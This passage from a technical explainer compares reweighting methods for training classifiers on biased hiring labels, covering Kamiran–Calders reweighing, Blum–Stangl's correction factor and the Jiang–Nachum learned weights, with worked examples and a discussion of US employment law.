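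*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. It also proves that ordinary training achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, with an excess error proportional to the amount of noise. A reweighting method can therefore improve on ordinary training only if its assumptions about the bias are roughly right.

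The model also assumes that bias affects only the label. A manager who underrates some employees may also give them less training or fewer important projects, which weakens the features on their next application. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models cannot faithfully represent biases that develop through complex interactions over time.

Blum and Stangl's results assume unlimited data. With η at 0.1 and a flip rate of 0.42, 52.2% of the people whom the best rule accepts have positive labels, so a large dataset leads to the right decision. If the data contain only 50 such people, negative labels outnumber positive ones with a probability of about one in three. The classifier may then reject the whole group even though the flip rate is below the threshold.

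## Simple weights set by group and label

Suppose an employer's archive contains the managers' verdicts on 200 applicants:

| | Positive labels | Negative labels | Base rate in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Group B | 30 | 70 | 30% |

If the employer suspects that the managers were too harsh on Group B, giving everyone in that group more weight may not correct the bias. Doubling the group's weight turns its 30 positives and 70 negatives into the equivalent of 60 and 140. The base rate is still 30%, and the majority label for any given features stays the same. The best decisions for Group B therefore don't change if the classifier can apply a separate rule to that group.

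If the classifier cannot tell the groups apart, the extra weight can do harm. Suppose 80 members of Group A and 20 members of Group B have the same features, 60% of each group are qualified, and the managers wrongly rejected half of the qualified people in Group B. The data then contain 54 positive labels out of 100, 48 from Group A and 6 from Group B. Most labels are positive, so the classifier accepts everyone, which is the better choice because 60% are qualified. If an employer weights Group B by 4 to give the groups equal influence, the positive labels have a weight of 72 out of 160, or 45%, and the classifier rejects everyone.

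Ceccon and colleagues compared including a group fully with omitting it, which is equivalent to a weight of zero. After they flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, the average gap in true positive rates was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that omission helps. They suggest, however, that giving a group more weight does little to help it when its labels are biased.

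An employer might also choose the wrong group to emphasize. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* found the same reversal in census data as in tweets. The classifier seemed more accurate for women than for men when judged by the recorded labels, but was less accurate for women under simulated true labels. A rule that gives more weight to the group with the lower measured accuracy would have emphasized men.

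### Making group and label independent

To change the balance between a group's positive and negative labels, the two labels need different weights. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, proposed a simple way to choose them, which Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, developed further under the name "reweighing". Every example from group a with label y gets the weight

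W(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y),

where each P is a share of the training data. The numerator is the share of examples that would have this group and label if the two were statistically independent, meaning that every group had the same base rate. The denominator is the actual share. Combinations that are rarer than independence implies get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

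Half of the 200 applicants belong to Group B and 45% have positive labels, so independence would put 22.5% of the applicants in Group B with a positive label. The actual share is 15%, which gives a weight of 22.5/15 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the other weights:

| | Count | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 60 | 22.5% | 30% | 0.75 | 45 |
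| Group A, negative | 40 | 27.5% | 20% | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group B, positive | 30 | 22.5% | 15% | 1.5 | 45 |
| Group B, negative | 70 | 27.5% | 35% | 0.786 | 55 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 45%, the same as the original rate for all 200 applicants. Each group's total weight is still 100, so neither group counts for more than before.

Kamiran and Calders chose to keep the overall rate fixed. They had in mind cases such as a bank that can make only so many loans or a university that can admit only so many students, where Group B can get more places only if Group A gets fewer.

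The method also assumes that the gap between the groups should not exist. In an example from Kamiran and Calders, several researchers survey hospital patients, each in a different region, and answer vague questions such as whether a patient is anxious. If patients in one region seem unusually anxious, the more likely explanation may be that the researcher there diagnoses anxiety more readily, and if so, it makes sense to remove the difference between regions. Applying this reasoning to the employer's archive means attributing the whole gap between 60% and 30% to the managers.

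### Relabeling and resampling

Kamiran and Calders also tested methods that change the data itself. One of them, "massaging", trains a model to score everyone's chance of a positive label, then changes the highest-scoring negatives in the disadvantaged group to positive and an equal number of the lowest-scoring positives in the advantaged group to negative. In the employer's archive, 15 changes in each direction would bring both groups to 45%.

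Choosing borderline cases makes sense for Group B. Suppose the managers wrongly rejected half of the group's qualified applicants. Among 100 people who each have a 90% chance of being qualified, 55 would have negative labels, and 45 of those labels would be wrong. Among 100 people with a 10% chance, 95 would have negative labels, and only 5 would be wrong. Negative labels on high-scoring people are therefore the most likely to be wrong. But if Group A's labels are all correct, each of the 15 changes there introduces a new error.

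Software that cannot use weights can use resampling instead. "Uniform sampling" draws examples at random, with replacement, until each combination of group and label reaches its weighted count. For the archive, that means 45 positives and 55 negatives from each group. "Preferential sampling" reaches the same counts by duplicating and deleting the examples closest to the boundary between acceptance and rejection, because Kamiran and Calders expected discrimination to affect those cases most.

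They tested these methods on several datasets, including US census records in which a positive label means an income above $50,000. The share of positive labels was 19.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted positive labels at a rate 16.5 points higher for men, and removing sex from the features left the gap almost unchanged at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling reduced it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

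Reweighing also kept accuracy high, but relabeling and preferential sampling were generally better at combining high accuracy with a small gap. This is likely because they concentrate on borderline cases, where a small change in the data can alter a prediction.

Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so these results do not show that any of the methods recovered the true ones. They acknowledged that this measure is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. But they argued that any alternative would require assumptions about which labels were wrong, and that the test would then favor methods built on the same assumptions.

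Reweighing has since become a standard tool and is included in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. But the weights guarantee equal base rates only in the weighted training data. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) confirmed that they reduced the base-rate gap in that data to zero on three benchmark datasets. In simulations with biased labels and scarce groups, *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that weights based on group and label usually made predictions modestly fairer but left gaps. Two groups with the same average probability of a positive label can still have different shares of people above the classifier's cutoff.

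### Raising only Group B's positives

Blum and Stangl assume that Group A's labels are correct, so they keep all of that group's weights at 1. In Group B, they keep the negatives at 1 and multiply the weight of the positives by a factor Z, chosen to give both groups the same ratio of positives to negatives. That ratio is 60/40 = 1.5 for Group A and 30/70 ≈ 0.43 for Group B, so Z is 1.5/(30/70) = 3.5. Group B's 30 positives then count as 105 against 70 negatives, which gives a weighted base rate of 60%, the same as Group A's.

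In their model the two groups have the same true base rate, so Group A's rate, p, applies to both. At a flip rate of ν, Group B's observed base rate is p(1 − ν), and the factor becomes

Z = (1 − p(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − p)).

In the archive, p is 0.6. Group B's observed rate is half that, so the implied flip rate is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. An employer can therefore compute Z from the four counts without knowing which labels are wrong.

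Under these assumptions, 60 members of Group B are qualified and the managers rejected half of them. A weight of 2 would make the remaining 30 positives count as 60, but the 30 wrongly rejected people are still in the data as negatives. The group would then have 60 positives and 70 negatives, making it 46% positive, so a weight of 3.5 is required to reach 60%.

Z also increases Group B's total weight from 100 to 175. This makes no difference if the classifier can apply a separate rule to each group, but it gives Group B more influence over a shared rule. An employer who wants to avoid that can multiply all of Group B's weights by 100/175. The positives then have a weight of 2 and the negatives 0.571, which keeps the base rate at 60% and brings the total back to 100.

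### The effect on Group A

Kamiran and Calders' weights and Blum and Stangl's factor make the same adjustment to one group relative to the other. The odds multiplier, the weight on a group's positives divided by the weight on its negatives, shows why. In Kamiran and Calders' method it simplifies to

odds multiplier = odds in the whole dataset / odds in the group.

For the archive, this is 0.545 for Group A and 1.909 for Group B, which is 3.5 times as large. The odds in the whole dataset cancel in this ratio, leaving Group A's odds divided by Group B's, which is the definition of Z. With Blum and Stangl's weights, the multipliers are 1 and 3.5.

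The methods differ in the weighted positive rate they give both groups. Suppose ten applicants from Group A have identical features and six of them have positive labels. If those labels are correct, the classifier should accept all ten. Kamiran and Calders' weights reduce the total weight of the six positives to 4.5 and raise that of the four negatives to 5.5, so the classifier rejects all ten.

Suppose six of Group B's ten applicants are also qualified, but the managers rejected three of them. Kamiran and Calders' weights again give each group 4.5 positives and 5.5 negatives, so the classifier makes the same mistake. Blum and Stangl's weights leave Group A at six positives and four negatives and change Group B's three positives and seven negatives to 10.5 and 7, so the classifier accepts everyone. Both methods treat the two groups equally here, but only Blum and Stangl's gives the right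 answer.

Measured accuracy would not reveal this difference. A classifier that matches all 200 recorded labels would have to reject 15 of Group A's recorded positives and accept 15 of Group B's recorded negatives to equalize selection rates while still accepting 90 people. To equalize them at Group A's rate, it would have to accept 30 of Group B's recorded negatives. Either way, it would disagree with 30 recorded labels, and its measured accuracy would fall to 85%. Kamiran and Calders prove that no classifier can close a gap of this size with a smaller loss of measured accuracy.

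The true accuracy could be quite different. If the managers wrongly rejected exactly the 30 people whom the classifier accepts in the second case, its decisions are right for all 200 applicants. A classifier that accepts 45 people from each group would then reject at least 15 qualified applicants in each.

Kamiran and Calders' weights lower Group A's rate less when Group A makes up a larger share of the applicants. If 180 of the 200 applicants belonged to Group A and the base rates were unchanged, the overall rate would be 57%. The weights would then lower Group A's rate only from 60% to 57% and raise Group B's from 30% to 57%, a result close to Blum and Stangl's.

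In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this harm in 3,000 rounds of simulated data where the labels were correct and the groups' base rates really differed. When the group with the higher rate made up 20% of the data, the classifier missed 36.8% of that group's positives with Kamiran and Calders' weights, up from 30.7% without them. When that group made up 80% of the data, the increase was only 2.0 percentage points. The pattern held for all six types of classifier they tested. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so an employer who checked only overall accuracy would not notice the harm.

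Every label in these simulations was correct, so the weights had no error to correct. Ionescu and colleagues note that if the labels undercount one group's cases, raising that group's predicted risk may correct the error. Their result is still relevant to biased labels because Group A's labels may be correct even when Group B's are not. Kamiran and Calders' method is reasonable if the number of places is fixed, or if the managers were too generous to Group A as well as too harsh on Group B. If the only errors are wrongful rejections in Group B, they don't justify lowering Group A's predictions.

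### The proof that Z restores the best classifier

In Blum and Stangl's model, ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects everyone in Group B when the flip rate is 0.5. Blum and Stangl prove that training with the factor Z recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier, as long as flipped labels are the only bias. Z has to be large enough that the trained classifier accepts the people the Bayes-optimal one accepts, but not so large that it also accepts people it should reject.

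Among the members of Group B whom the best rule accepts, a share (1 − η)(1 − ν) have positive labels, where η is again the irreducible error. The weighted positives must outnumber the negatives, which include both unqualified and wrongly rejected people:

Z × (1 − η)(1 − ν) > η + (1 − η)ν.

Among the members whom the best rule rejects, only η(1 − ν) have positive labels, and these must remain a minority after weighting:

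Z × η(1 − ν) < (1 − η) + ην.

Dividing the first condition by 1 − η and the second by η, then substituting the formula for Z, combines them into one line:

η/(1 − η) + ν < 1 + ν × p/(1 − p) < (1 − η)/η + ν.

Each of the three expressions is linear in the flip rate ν, so if the inequalities hold at ν = 0 and ν = 1, they hold for every value in between.

- When ν is 0, the line becomes η/(1 − η) < 1 < (1 − η)/η, which is true because η is below one half.
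- When ν is 1, it becomes 1/(1 − η) < 1/(1 − p) < 1/η, which is true if the base rate p lies between η and 1 − η. It does, because the group is a mixture of people whose probability of being qualified is 1 − η and people for whom it is η.

The weighted majority is therefore correct on both sides of the best rule, for any flip rate below 1. In the archive, with ν at 0.5 and η at 0.1, any weight between about 1.2 and 19 on Group B's positives would give the right decisions, so 3.5 is well within range. If η is 0.3, the range narrows to between about 1.9 and 5.7.

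Kamiran and Calders' odds multiplier for Group B, 1.909, also falls inside both ranges, but only barely in the second case, and it becomes too small once η exceeds about 0.31. Either method can therefore restore the best rule in this example when the features are informative. The choice between them matters more when many applicants are hard to judge.

The proof depends on several assumptions, including equal base rates, which follow in the model from equal acceptance and error rates. Equal base rates justify using Group A's odds as the target for Group B. If the true base rates differ, Z treats the real difference as label bias and can overcorrect.

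Such a wide range of weights works because of the assumption that errors are uniform, so that everyone on the same side of the best rule has the same probability of being qualified. Real applicants differ more, and matching the groups' overall odds does not guarantee the right decision for those close to the cutoff.

Blum and Stangl also let the classifier use group membership, or assume that it can infer membership from other features. Kamiran and Calders prefer to use group membership only to compute the weights, not to make predictions, partly because an employer may be legally accountable for treating applicants differently by group. Their results on census data were similar either way, but Blum and Stangl's guarantee applies when the classifier can use a different rule for each group.

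Finally, the proof assumes unlimited data, while an archive of 200 people gives only a rough estimate of Z. The usual formula for uncertainty in an odds ratio gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 6.3 around 3.5. Every value in that interval would still lead to the right decisions if η is 0.1, but if η is 0.3, a value near the top would make the classifier accept everyone in Group B.

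## The Jiang–Nachum method for learning the weights

Weights computed from counts give both groups the same base rate in the weighted data, but a classifier trained on that data can still favor one group. Jiang and Nachum instead retrain the classifier repeatedly, adjusting the weights until its predictions meet a chosen fairness criterion. They derive the form of the weights from an assumption about how labelers make errors. They prove that if this assumption holds, training on the weighted biased labels is equivalent to training on true labels, though for a somewhat different mix of people.

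### The assumption about labelers

Jiang and Nachum model a labeler who tries to be accurate but is biased, perhaps unconsciously. Let p be the true probability of a positive label for people with given features, and q the observed probability. They assume that p satisfies the chosen fairness criterion, and that q is as close to p as possible while violating the criterion by some fixed amount.

They measure closeness by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no label it is

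KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows faster than the distance between them. If p is 0.6, the divergence is about 0.02 when q is 0.5 and about 0.18 when q is 0.3, so tripling the error multiplies the divergence by about nine. The labels closest to the truth therefore spread the bias over many people instead of concentrating it on a few.

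Jiang and Nachum express the fairness criterion using a constraint function c, which assigns a number to each pair of person and label. A set of predictions is fair if the average of c, weighted by the predicted probabilities, is zero. For demographic parity, c is 0 for a negative label. For a positive label, it is −1 for people outside Group B and 1/p − 1 for people in it, where p is Group B's share of the population. The average then equals Group B's positive rate minus the overall rate.

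The employer's archive from the previous section has 60 positive and 40 negative labels for Group A, and 30 positive and 70 negative labels for Group B. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so c for a positive label is 1 in Group B and −1 in Group A. The average of c is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.15, which is Group B's positive rate (30%) minus the overall rate (45%).

### From the assumption to the weights

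Minimizing the divergence while holding the bias fixed is a constrained optimization problem. The usual technique, Lagrange multipliers, adds the constraint to the quantity to minimize, multiplied by an unknown coefficient λ. For people with given features, the labeler's probability q then minimizes

KL + λ × c × q,

where c is the value for a positive label. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

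ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − λc.

The ratio q/(1 − q) is the odds of a positive label. Taking exponentials of both sides and rearranging gives

true odds = observed odds × exp(λc),

where exp(λc) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power λc. With several groups or criteria, the exponent is a sum, and the general result is that the true probability of each label is proportional to its observed probability times exp(λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + …).

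With the demographic parity constraint, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If the factor for Group B is 1/3.5, a true probability of 60% becomes 30%, 90% becomes 72% and 10% becomes 3%. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 do not change, so these labelers never misjudge people who are certainly qualified or certainly unqualified. In Blum and Stangl's model, labelers reject even certainly qualified people at the flip rate.

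The assumption also implies that the managers were too generous to Group A, because c is negative there and the same λ that lowers Group B's odds raises Group A's. If the employer's archive contained only group and label, the true base rate would be about 44.5% in both groups. That is close to the 45% that Kamiran and Calders' weights produce, and well below the 60% that follows if Group A's labels are correct.

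The assumption fixes the exact form of the bias, though Jiang and Nachum call it minimal and natural. They say they chose this measure of closeness because it leads to a simple formula, and they acknowledge that another would be possible. They do not test the assumption on real labelers' decisions. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, an African-American name multiplied the odds of a callback by about 0.59 for stronger résumés and 0.71 for weaker ones. The assumption implies that the two factors are equal, although chance could explain the difference.

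### Why weighted training can recover the true labels

The formula for the true odds leads directly to the weights. Each example gets

- exp(λc)/(1 + exp(λc)) if its label is positive
- 1/(1 + exp(λc)) if its label is negative.

The two weights add up to 1, and their ratio, the odds multiplier, is exp(λc). In Theorem 1, Jiang and Nachum prove in four steps that training with these weights on biased labels is equivalent to training on true labels for a population with a different mix of features.

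1. Among people with the same features, the average weighted loss of a prediction f is w₁ × q × ℓ(f, 1) + w₀ × (1 − q) × ℓ(f, 0), where w₁ and w₀ are the weights on positive and negative labels.
2. The weights turn the observed odds into the true odds, so w₁ × q and w₀ × (1 − q) are in the same ratio as p and 1 − p. They therefore equal φ × p and φ × (1 − p), where φ is their sum.
3. The average weighted loss is then φ × [p × ℓ(f, 1) + (1 − p) × ℓ(f, 0)]. The expression in brackets is the average loss on true labels.
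4. Averaging over all features gives the loss on true labels in a population where each person counts φ times.

With an odds multiplier of 3.5, the weights are about 0.78 for positive labels and 0.22 for negative ones. Suppose ten applicants from Group B have identical features and three of them have positive labels. The positives have a total weight of 2.33 and the negatives 1.56, so the weighted share of positives is 60%, which is the true probability under the assumption. But the ten applicants count as 3.9 people. Ten others with seven positive labels would count as 6.1, so the shifted population contains more of the applicants whom the managers liked.

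This shift is harmless if the classifier is flexible enough to fit the true probability for every combination of features, because the best prediction for one kind of applicant then does not depend on how much weight that kind gets. A simpler classifier has to trade accuracy on some applicants for accuracy on others, and the shift can change that tradeoff.

Suppose the classifier cannot tell two kinds of Group B applicant apart, and the correct odds multiplier is 3, which makes the weights 0.75 and 0.25:

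| | Applicants | Qualified | Positive labels | Weight of positives | Weight of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 100 | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Weak applicants | 130 | 26 | 10 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Total | 230 | 101 | 60 | 45 | 42.5 |

The weights recover the right proportions within each row, 75% and 20%. Only 101 of the 230 applicants are qualified, so a classifier that must treat them all alike should reject them. But the weighted positives outnumber the weighted negatives, so the classifier accepts everyone. Dividing each weight by φ would remove the shift, but the employer would first have to estimate every applicant's observed probability.

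Jiang and Nachum's main experiments use logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features and is simple enough for this problem to arise. Their theorems about accuracy assume a much more flexible learner.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Theorem 2 concerns a learner that can choose any sufficiently smooth function of D numerical features. It assumes that the true and observed probabilities also vary smoothly, and that the weights use the correct λ. With a large enough number of examples n, the typical difference between the learned and true probabilities is then very likely to be at most

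constant × n^(−1/(4 + 2D)).

The bound shrinks to zero as the data grow, so the method eventually recovers the true probabilities. But the bound shrinks very slowly when there are many features. To halve it, an employer needs 64 times as much data with one feature, 256 times as much with two, and about 17 million times as much with ten.

Theorem 3 improves the bound when the features are closely related. If ten measurements of an applicant vary along only two dimensions, the 10 in the formula becomes a 2, and the learner does not need those dimensions as input. Both results are upper limits, so the actual error may fall faster. They are best read as proof that the method works in principle, since they give no useful error estimate for an archive of ordinary size.

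### The training loop

The employer does not know λ, so Jiang and Nachum's Algorithm 1 searches for it:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights, starting each group's λ at 0.
2. For each listed group, subtract the overall rate of positive predictions from the group's rate. The result is the violation.
3. Subtract the violation, multiplied by a step size, from the group's λ.
4. Recompute the weights and retrain.
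5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

If a group's rate is too low, its violation is negative and its λ rises. The group's positive examples then gain weight and its negative examples lose weight, which pushes the next classifier to accept more of the group. The employer can measure the violation on the training data or on separate validation data. Jiang and Nachum used a step size of 1 and 100 repetitions in all their experiments.

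The table shows one update on the employer's archive, with both groups listed and a step size of 1. For simplicity, the classifier's only input is an applicant's group, so it predicts that group's weighted base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative labels | 60 and 40 | 30 and 70 |
| First prediction | 60% | 30% |
| Violation | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 |
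| New λ | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Odds multiplier, exp(λ) | 0.861 | 1.162 |
| Weight on each positive | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| Weight on each negative | 0.537 | 0.463 |
| Weighted positives and negatives | 27.8 and 21.5 | 16.1 and 32.4 |
| Next prediction | 56.4% | 33.2% |

The gap falls from 30 points to about 23. After ten updates it is about two points, and further updates bring both groups to 44.5%.

The result depends on which groups the employer lists. The algorithm's exponent contains only the λ of each listed group a person belongs to, while the derivation uses the constraint function c, which also affects people outside the group. When the employer lists both groups, the algorithm and the derivation divide the correction between the groups in the same way. When the employer lists only Group B, Group A's positives and negatives keep equal weights, and the loop raises Group B to 60%. The odds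 multiplier is then 3.5, the same as Blum and Stangl's factor Z.

The two methods still divide the total weight between the groups differently. Blum and Stangl's factor gives Group B more total weight than Group A, while the Jiang–Nachum version gives Group A 50 and Group B about 39, so Group B has less influence over a shared rule.

Groups can also overlap. For census data, Jiang and Nachum listed men, women, Black people and White people as groups. A Black woman's exponent is the sum of the coefficients for women and for Black people, so her odds multiplier is the product of the two groups' multipliers. If those were 1.5 and 1.4, hers would be 2.1. The method cannot represent a bias against Black women larger than this product unless the employer lists them as a separate group.

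None of the three theorems proves that the loop finds the correct λ. It probably does with unlimited data and a flexible classifier, because the gap in average predicted probability shrinks steadily as the correction grows and reaches zero at only one point. This argument fails if the employer counts yes-or-no decisions instead, because equal selection rates may require a different λ from equal average probabilities. Also, if many applicants have identical features, a small change in weights can switch all of them from rejection to acceptance, and the loop may jump back and forth without settling.

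The method's main practical advantage over computing weights from counts is that it adjusts the weights based on the classifier's predictions. If the first correction leaves a gap in the predictions, the next round increases the correction. In a test with deliberately mislabeled images of digits, the method came close to the accuracy of training on true labels, and in comparisons on standard datasets it often left the smallest fairness violation. The drawback is that the classifier must be trained repeatedly, 101 times with Jiang and Nachum's settings.

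### Criteria that depend on the true labels

The derivation works best for demographic parity, because an employer can calculate its constraint function from group membership alone. The functions for equal opportunity and equalized odds contain the true label probabilities, which the method is supposed to recover.

With equal opportunity, each person's exponent is proportional to their true probability of being qualified. If the correct odds multiplier is 3.5 for someone who is certainly qualified, it is about 3.1 for someone with a true probability of 0.9 and about 1.1 for someone with a true probability of 0.1. Jiang and Nachum's loop instead learns one constant for each combination of group and label. Everyone in a group then has the same odds multiplier, and Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that the weights recover the true labels.

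When measuring the violation, Jiang and Nachum also substitute people with positive recorded labels for truly qualified people in the true positive rate. This can make Group B's rate look too high. If the bias multiplies the group's odds of a positive label by 1/3.5, applicants with a 0.9 true probability of being qualified keep 80% of their positive labels, while those with a 0.6 probability keep only half. The strongest applicants, whom a classifier is most likely to accept, therefore make up too large a share of the recorded positives, and the loop may stop before the groups have equal true positive rates.

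For equalized odds, each group has two coefficients. The loop raises the weight on a group's positives if its measured true positive rate is too low, and the weight on its negatives if its false positive rate is too high. If Group B has both problems, perhaps because the features are less informative for its members, both weights rise. Their ratio may then barely change, and the group counts for more overall. A classifier that already has a separate rule for each group would gain little from the added weight.

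### Whether US law favors weights over new labels

In 2019 Jiang and Nachum argued that changing labels or features "may be legally prohibited" because it can amount to training on falsified data, and that reweighting is closer to legal standards. In the version they published in 2020, they wrote only that altering data may have legal implications, and they described reweighting as closer to intuition.

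Jiang and Nachum cite *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) for the point about falsified data. In the abstract, however, Barocas and Selbst warn that altering the results after data mining is complete would be legally contested, and relabeling and reweighting both happen earlier. They also write that there is often no obvious way to rid historical data of past discrimination, which is a problem for both methods. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone recommends the step that Jiang and Nachum consider risky, arguing that developers should modify training data to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

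In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, which is called disparate treatment. Courts have also applied it to disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Group-based weights can reduce disparate impact, but they treat examples differently according to group.

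Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, explains that a 1991 amendment prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests. Whether a machine-learning model counts as such a test is unsettled. A classifier that applies a separate rule to each group resembles the prohibited practice more closely than one that uses group membership only to compute training weights.

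*Stretching Human Laws* (2022) proposes this distinction as a compromise in which the system can use race during training but not when it evaluates applicants. The Jiang–Nachum method can work this way, and Jiang and Nachum's experiments include a version in which the classifier is not given the protected group. The compromise has a technical drawback, because even with perfect weights, such a classifier cannot apply a separate rule to each group.

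*Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that the timing should not decide the legal question and that the purpose also matters. In one example, a designer finds that supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. The article argues that removing those ratings from the model's inputs does not discriminate against White employees, because they had no right to an unfair advantage. The same reasoning could support weights that correct a documented error in the labels.

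The argument is weaker for an employer who has evidence only of a gap. According to *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a model designed to produce proportional outcomes for their own sake is likely to face close legal scrutiny, and it is quite uncertain whether developers may repeatedly modify and test a model until a disparity disappears. Algorithm 1 does this when the criterion is demographic parity.

The legal risk has since grown. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives members of majority and minority groups the same protection. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which concludes that federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The office wrote that even neutral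 actions are intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance." On that view, hiding race from the finished classifier would not protect an employer who chose the weights to equalize selection rates across racial groups.

The opinion leaves some room for corrections, but not much. It accepts that the Supreme Court has allowed race-based decisions to remedy specific instances of past discrimination, and it cites an earlier ruling that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. A difference in base rates, the only evidence that the Jiang–Nachum method requires, would probably not be enough.

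The opinion is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII or end disparate-impact claims by private parties or under state law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, who chaired the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from 2021 to 2025, rejects the opinion's reasoning. She argues that the law prohibits only unjustified disparate impact and does not force employers to favor any group. She also objects to the opinion's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about drawing electoral districts by race.

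An employer with biased labels may therefore face legal risk from applicants whom an uncorrected model disadvantages, or from applicants who lose places because of a correction. Reweighting the examples instead of changing their labels does little to reduce either risk. The employer could better justify a correction with independent evidence that the managers' judgments were wrong, such as equal later performance by people they rated differently.

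## Which labeling errors each set of weights can undo

Kamiran and Calders' weights, Blum and Stangl's factor and the Jiang–Nachum method all multiply a group's odds of a positive label by a constant when each person belongs to one group and the goal is demographic parity. They come from different arguments and set the constant in different ways, so they suit different kinds of bias. None exactly undoes the random rejection of qualified people, but the classifier's decisions can still be right.

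### One constant for each group

The table shows the weights for the employer's archive, which has 60 positive and 40 negative labels for Group A and 30 positive and 70 negative labels for Group B. In the Jiang–Nachum rows, the classifier's only input is the applicant's group.

| | Odds multipliers, A and B | Total weights, A and B | Resulting positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders | 0.545 and 1.909 | 100 and 100 | 45% |
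| Blum and Stangl | 1 and 3.5 | 100 and 175 | 60% |
| Jiang–Nachum, both groups listed | 0.535 and 1.871 | 47 and 44 | 44.5% |
| Jiang–Nachum, only Group B listed | 1 and 3.5 | 50 and 39 | 60% |

In every row, Group B's multiplier is 3.5 times Group A's. Only Kamiran and Calders' weights preserve each group's total weight.

Ionescu and colleagues show that in logistic regression, Kamiran and Calders' weights multiply each group's odds by a constant, which adds a constant to the log-odds. This holds exactly in large samples if the model has the correct form and includes group membership. In their simulations, the weights multiplied the odds for the group with more positives by about 0.77 when that group made up 20% of the data and by about 0.93 when it made up 80%.

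A constant multiplier also has the same effect as a new cutoff. Elkan (2001) proved a general formula for this in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and the *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, gives a simple form of it. Multiplying the weight of the positives by (1 − t)/t makes a method that normally uses a cutoff of one half behave as if the cutoff were t. A weight of 3.5 therefore corresponds to accepting members of Group B whose observed probability exceeds 22%.

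Favier and colleagues similarly point out that a fairness correction that preserves the order of scores within each group can change decisions only by moving the groups' cutoffs. An employer with accurate probability estimates could therefore skip the weights and choose a cutoff for each group. Weights are more useful when the finished classifier does not know an applicant's group, because the employer then cannot apply separate cutoffs.

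The equivalence is less reliable for decision trees, which repeatedly split the data by feature. Elkan proves that with one splitting rule, changing the balance of positives and negatives does not affect which splits the tree makes as it grows. With other standard rules the effect is usually small, but later pruning of branches can be very sensitive to the balance. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and adjusting the cutoff afterwards.

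### Overlapping groups and other criteria

The Jiang–Nachum method can handle many overlapping groups with few coefficients. Weights computed from counts need a separate value for each combination of attributes and label. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the number as 2^(k+1) for k yes-or-no attributes, or 8 for two attributes and 2,048 for ten. Many of those combinations would contain too few people for a reliable weight. The Jiang–Nachum method needs only one coefficient per listed group, or 20 if the employer lists both values of ten attributes. It needs fewer because it assumes that a person's multiplier is the product of the multipliers for their groups.

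The method can also use criteria other than demographic parity. Jiang and Nachum's version for equal opportunity changes the size of a group's multiplier but still applies the same multiplier to everyone in the group.

The size can matter a great deal. In an example from Blum and Stangl, Group B has 60 qualified and 180 unqualified applicants, and the features separate them perfectly. Two thirds of the unqualified applicants are missing from the archive, and the managers rejected half of the qualified ones. The archive then has 30 positive labels and 90 negative ones, a base rate of 25%. That is also the true base rate in both groups, so weights computed from counts make no correction. But the qualified applicants' labels are split 30 to 30, so one more wrongful rejection would lead the classifier to reject them all.

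The Jiang–Nachum method would make no correction for demographic parity either, because the average predicted probability is 25% in both groups. Equal opportunity works better here because the managers' errors do not depend on the features. The best rule therefore accepts the same share of recorded positives in each group, while a classifier that rejects all of Group B does not. Blum and Stangl prove that the most accurate classifier satisfying equal opportunity on such data is the best rule if Group A is large enough and the features are informative enough. The Jiang–Nachum method should also succeed here with equal opportunity, because it would raise the weight on Group B's positives until the classifier accepted the qualified applicants.

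### Three causes of a low base rate

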